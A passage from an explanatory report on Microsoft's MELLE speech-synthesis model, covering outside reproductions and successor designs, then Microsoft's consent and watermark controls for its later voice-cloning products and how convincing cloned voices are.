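Yeh and colleagues tried the original flux loss, with weights from 0.1 to 0.6, but it made training unstable. Adding absolute errors, changing the weight of the KL term and training for up to 400,000 steps didn't help noticeably. They suspect that removing silences is critical to the original result, and acknowledge they may have missed implementation details.

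Zhang and colleagues kept phonemes, trimmed silences and the original flux loss, the three features most likely to matter. Trained on 706 hours of LibriSpeech, their MELLE had a word error rate of 2.78% on continuation, measured with HuBERT, fairly close to MELLE-limited's 2.22%. But on the cross-sentence task its rate was 8.76%, against 2.80% for MELLE-limited. The lack of these features may explain much of Yeh and colleagues' result, but Microsoft's cross-sentence performance has not been fully reproduced. The smaller training set seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

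Yeh and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that training pulls MELLE's prediction towards a single Gaussian around the true frame. After a pause, the next frame could be either more silence or the start of a word. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent both possibilities. If the peak is at silence, a random draw will almost certainly be silence too, because independent noise in 80 bands is very unlikely to produce the start of a word. A model that assigns probabilities to codes can give 70% to silence and 30% to speech, so it will eventually draw speech.

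MELD puts this into practice with a fixed codebook of 8,192 typical mel-spectrogram frames. At each step the Transformer assigns probabilities to these codes, and the system uses them to draw one at random. Another network then combines the chosen code with the Transformer's state to produce a frame of real numbers, so the output keeps the detail of a continuous frame. MELD's word error rates were 2.4% and 1.9%. Its speaker similarity was 0.872, against 0.826 for the rebuilt MELLE, measured with a different speaker-recognition model from the one Microsoft used.

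MELD's main loss is a bound on the probability of the training data, a justification that MELLE's ad hoc objective lacks. But MELD also needs a term outside that bound, the penalty on slow change, without which the error rates rise to 6.0% and 3.7%. This supports Meng and colleagues' view that a model of mel-spectrogram frames needs some pressure to keep its output changing, even if their version proved hard to train.

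### Where the idea stands

Guan and colleagues designed VoxMel to stop the model from copying past sound and building up small errors as it feeds full frames back into itself. Their remedy is to feed back only a coarse version of the spectrogram. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b, VoxMel computes the average and half the difference:

c = (a + b)/2, d = (a − b)/2

Adding d to c recovers a, and subtracting it recovers b, so nothing is lost. VoxMel first applies this to pairs of frequency bands, then to pairs of frames. The averages make up a quarter of the numbers but hold 92.9% of the variance. A language model generates these averages step by step. Two more networks then generate the differences, each working on the whole utterance in parallel, and the language model never receives their output.

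Guan and colleagues tested this with a small model on English speech. The model got 30.35% of words wrong when it predicted full frames, and 1.90% with the split along both time and frequency. Without the correct text, its prediction loss rose by 1.10% for full frames and by 4.53% for the split version, which suggests that the split version relied more on the text. The full-frame model was not MELLE and had no flux loss. Its error rate resembles that of MELLE without its two special devices, which got 23.21% of words wrong in Microsoft's cross-sentence test.

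The largest VoxMel has a word error rate of 1.98% and a similarity score of 0.721 on LibriSpeech, against MELLE's 2.10% and 0.625. The error rates come from different recognisers, Whisper for VoxMel and HuBERT for MELLE, so the 0.12-point difference means little. The gain in similarity is much larger, and may come partly from VoxMel's 100,000 hours of training speech, newer vocoder and larger language model, as well as from the split.

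VoxMel is unusual because its language model still predicts mel-spectrograms. Most continuous-token systems now predict learned latents, which are lists of real numbers that a neural network computes from audio, usually fewer per second than mel-spectrogram frames. They generate each latent with a diffusion or flow-matching head, a small network that starts from random noise and refines it over several steps. Such a head can represent several distinct possibilities, unlike MELLE's single Gaussian. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places DiTAR, VoxCPM and Microsoft's VibeVoice in this group. *Continuous-Token Diffusion for Speaker-Referenced TTS in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes another model with a diffusion head, which has a word error rate of 1.95%, compared with 6.11% for VALL-E.

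In *SemaVoice*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the shift by saying that regression, as used in MELLE, favours average predictions and so produces over-smoothed speech with little variety. Zhang and colleagues' measurements support the point about variety, but speech from VALL-E, which uses discrete codes, was no more varied.

Learned latents don't stop errors from accumulating. Gao and colleagues point out that a codebook maps each imperfect prediction back to a valid entry, a correction that continuous systems lose. They also tested how much detail a latent should carry by varying the noise added to it. Less noise improved the reconstructed audio but made the latents harder for the language model to predict, and the speech it generated got worse. This weakens one of the original arguments for MELLE, because a more faithful representation of sound doesn't by itself lead to better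 synthetic speech.

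## Why did Microsoft keep MELLE as research, and what has it released since?

In its statements on MELLE, Microsoft gives no reason for keeping the model as research. It says it has no plans to release MELLE, and separately lists ways people could misuse it. Microsoft was already selling voice cloning to approved customers when it published MELLE. It has since released several more cloning systems, including one whose code it made public and removed eleven days later.

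### What Microsoft said about MELLE

In the July 2024 preprint and on the demonstration page, Microsoft calls MELLE "purely a research project". It suggests uses such as education, translation and accessibility, but warns that someone could use the model to fool a system that identifies people by voice or to impersonate a specific speaker. It also says that real-world use would require a procedure to make sure the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech.

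The ACL version of *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* keeps the risks and conditions but omits the preprint's sentence about having no plans and its invitation to report abuse. This probably doesn't mean the plans changed, since the demonstration page still included both in July 2026.

The conditions apply if someone extends the model "to unseen speakers in the real world". MELLE's purpose is to copy unseen speakers, so in practice the conditions cover any use outside the laboratory.

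Microsoft says it ran the experiments assuming that the user agrees to be the target speaker. But the test voices belonged to audiobook readers, and the researchers justify using the recordings by citing open licences, which don't show that the readers agreed to have their voices copied.

Microsoft doesn't explain how the approval procedure would confirm that the person giving approval owns the voice, or how accurate the detector would have to be. Accuracy matters because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real speech would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 genuine callers to a bank. Meng and colleagues didn't test a detector on MELLE's output or try to fool a voice-identification system with it.

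Microsoft withheld MELLE's code and weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work), along with a Mandarin version shown on the demonstration page. But it disclosed the method and main settings, and identified the public training data and vocoder it used. Two outside teams rebuilt the model from this information, though imperfectly, and a well-equipped university laboratory could manage a training run on 16 GPUs. Withholding the weights therefore hindered casual users much more than people willing to retrain the model.

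### VALL-E 2 and "too dangerous to release"

Microsoft had published VALL-E 2 a month earlier. The ethics statements on the two models' demonstration pages are identical except for the model's name, which suggests that Microsoft used standard wording rather than assessing each model separately.

Press coverage focused on VALL-E 2. Headline writers called it "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than anything in Microsoft's statement. PC Gamer asked whether the warning was really publicity.

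That suspicion has some basis. On the same page, Microsoft announces that VALL-E 2 has reached human parity for the first time, and a warning about misuse makes the achievement sound greater. Microsoft defines parity fairly narrowly, as scoring better than real recordings for word errors, naturalness and similarity on two particular datasets. But the warning reuses old wording and appears at the bottom of a research page, which makes it an unlikely way to seek attention.

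Caution is also a plausible motive, though not caution about voice cloning in general, since Microsoft had put a cloning service on general sale in May 2024, before it published either paper. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can choose its customers and cut them off, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

It is equally plausible that Microsoft, which already sold a voice-cloning product, had no commercial use for a research model trained on audiobooks. The public record doesn't show which of these motives mattered most.

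### How Microsoft's other systems meet the two conditions

Microsoft doesn't describe any of the following systems as based on MELLE, but they show how the company has handled consent and detection when outsiders could use a model.

| System | Released | Who can copy a new voice | Speaker's approval | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure personal voice | May 2024 | Approved customers | Recorded statement, checked against the voice samples | Watermark |
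| VibeVoice-TTS | August 2025; code removed in September | Anyone who has the weights and a copy of the code | Left to the user | Watermark |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | December 2025 | People who arrange it with Microsoft | Microsoft supplies the voices | Not mentioned |
| MAI-Voice-2 and 2.1 | June and October 2026 | Approved customers | Recorded statement | Not mentioned |

### Azure personal voice

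*Create personalized voices with Azure AI Speech* (Liao, 2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that the personal voice feature of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, was generally available. Customers still have to apply for access to the programming interface. During an earlier preview, Microsoft restricted the feature to approved uses, such as dubbing for films and television.

To create a voice, the customer uploads a recording of the speaker acknowledging that the customer will create and use a copy of the speaker's voice. Microsoft compares this recording with the voice samples to verify that both are of the same person. This blocks the simplest abuse, in which someone uploads a clip of a celebrity and records the consent statement themselves.

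However, the check is a form of voice identification, which Microsoft warns that MELLE could fool. An impostor could try to fake the consent statement in the victim's voice with another cloning tool. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* addresses part of this problem. Customers who offer personal voice in their own apps must make users record the voice samples inside the app, and must block existing recordings. They must also let users withdraw their voice at any time. These rules go well beyond MELLE's one-line condition, but they depend on each customer building the controls properly.

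Microsoft relies on a watermark to detect synthetic speech, a signal hidden in the audio that software can find. *Introducing the watermark algorithm for synthetic voice identification* (Cui, He and Zhao, 2022) presented the company's method two years before Zhao co-wrote the MELLE paper. In the personal voice preview, Microsoft said it adds a watermark that shows whether the speech came from Azure and which voice the customer used.

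This only partly meets MELLE's second condition. A general detector would have to recognise synthetic speech from any source, but Azure's watermark can identify only Azure's own output. Microsoft also offered the detection tool only to eligible customers who asked for it, so someone who received a suspicious phone call couldn't have used it.

Microsoft has continued to improve the service. On 30 July 2025, Li announced a new zero-shot model, DragonV2.1Neural, in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (2025). The technology site Neowin reported that the model made an average of 12.8% fewer word errors than the first Dragon model, and warned that it would increase the risk of deepfakes. In October 2026, Microsoft combined personal voice with a custom photo avatar, so that customers can give a copied voice and a matching face to an AI agent that answers questions in real time (*Turn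 enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes*, 2026).

### VibeVoice

Microsoft tried a much more open approach with VibeVoice-TTS, which it released as open source on 25 August 2025. The model can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Like MELLE, it predicts continuous tokens, but it uses 7.5 steps per second of audio instead of 62.5. Ninety minutes of speech therefore takes 40,500 steps, compared with 337,500 at MELLE's rate.

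On 5 September, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code. In a notice on the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page, the company says it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but doesn't describe what they did. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said the shutdown would be temporary, lasting until the company was confident enough to lift it. The current version includes no condition for bringing the code back.

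The withdrawal was incomplete. Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration, but its project page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Private users also share copies, including one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that duplicates another user's upload.

In the model card for this copy, Microsoft Research describes two technical safeguards, an imperceptible watermark and a log of requests that it checks for patterns of abuse. Both work better on a company's servers than on a user's computer, because a user with the code may be able to remove the step that adds the watermark, and Microsoft can't log requests that never reach it. On consent, Microsoft tells users they are responsible for obtaining their data legally and ethically.

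Microsoft found objectionable uses of VibeVoice within eleven days of releasing it, which is the strongest evidence that releasing MELLE's weights would have been risky. But the company hasn't said whether those uses involved impersonation. The release also shows that Microsoft's caution in 2024 wasn't a fixed policy, since a year later it published a more capable model with few controls.

In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, with stricter limits on voices. Users choose from a set of voices instead of supplying a recording, because Microsoft provides the speech prompts as embeddings, lists of numbers that the model can use directly. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the speech start sooner. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to contact the team. This removes the model's most dangerous feature without withholding the whole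 model, an option Microsoft could also have considered for MELLE.

### MAI-Voice

Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's MAI models, announced in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* that its first speech model, MAI-Voice-1, could now create custom voices from a few seconds of audio. Customers need Microsoft's approval and a recording of the speaker's consent to use this feature, according to the *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*.

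MAI-Voice-2 followed on 2 June 2026 with the same requirements. The *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the length of the speech prompt as 5 to 60 seconds, although Microsoft's developer instructions specify 10 to 120 seconds. At the launch, Microsoft AI wrote in *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) that it enforces consent "at the system level" and that unlicensed cloning is impossible. That is too strong if taken literally, because the model uses the personal voice procedure and its protection is only as reliable as the check on the recorded statement.

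The latest version, MAI-Voice-2.1, came out on 1 October 2026 and supports 23 languages. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* page, it clones a voice from five seconds of reference audio and costs $22 per million characters, which is roughly 18 hours of speech at an ordinary pace. The journalist Li Dan (李丹) reported in *微软上新三款语音AI模型* that its safeguards include a consent mechanism. Neither the recording nor the price is much of an obstacle to misuse, so preventing it depends mainly on controls on access.

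MAI-Voice therefore has a procedure for meeting MELLE's first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the second. Microsoft AI mentions neither a watermark nor a detector on the product page or in the MAI-Voice-2 model card. Customers clone voices through the personal voice service, so Azure's watermark may apply to those voices too, but Microsoft doesn't confirm this in its MAI-Voice documentation.

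### How convincing are cloned voices?

Microsoft AI's own listening tests suggest that people now struggle to tell its best synthetic speech from real speech. In the MAI-Voice-2 test, which gathered 2,222 responses across 11 languages, listeners preferred the synthetic version in 45.5% of responses and the human recording in 44%, with the rest tied. The gap of about 33 responses is well within what chance could produce.

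The test of MAI-Voice-2.1 and its faster version had 4,000 listeners. Microsoft AI reports that 50.3% rated the synthetic voice at least as human-like as human recordings, while 49.7% rated the human recordings higher. The first figure includes ties, so if even 1% of listeners rated the two equally, more listeners favoured the human recordings than favoured the synthetic voice.

In a quiz on the same page, Microsoft AI claims that two in three listeners picked a synthetic voice as the real one, but it doesn't say how many clips they chose from. If one clip in three was real, random guessing would produce the same result. That would still mean listeners couldn't identify the real voice, but not that the synthetic voices sounded more real.

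These tests measure whether speech sounds human. Impersonation also requires it to sound like a particular person, often to someone who knows that person well. Microsoft AI says that in evaluations of speaker similarity, MAI-Voice-2's output was indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice, but it gives no figures. A phone call might make deception easier, since the line removes some of the detail that could reveal a clone and the caller can pressure the listener.

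MELLE's speaker similarity scores are indirect evidence of how well its clones might fool voice-identification systems. Such a system typically compares a caller's voice with a stored recording and accepts the caller if the similarity score passes a threshold. MELLE's cross-sentence average is 0.625, against 0.779 for real speech, so its clones are, on average, easier to reject than the real speaker. These averages aren't enough to work out how many clones would be accepted, because that also depends on how widely the scores vary and where the system sets its threshold, which depends on how high strangers' voices score.

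An attacker could also improve the odds by generating many versions and submitting the best, much as Meng and colleagues suggest for ordinary users. The speaker-recognition model Meng's team used to score speech is publicly available, and taking the best of five attempts closes about a quarter of the gap to real speech.
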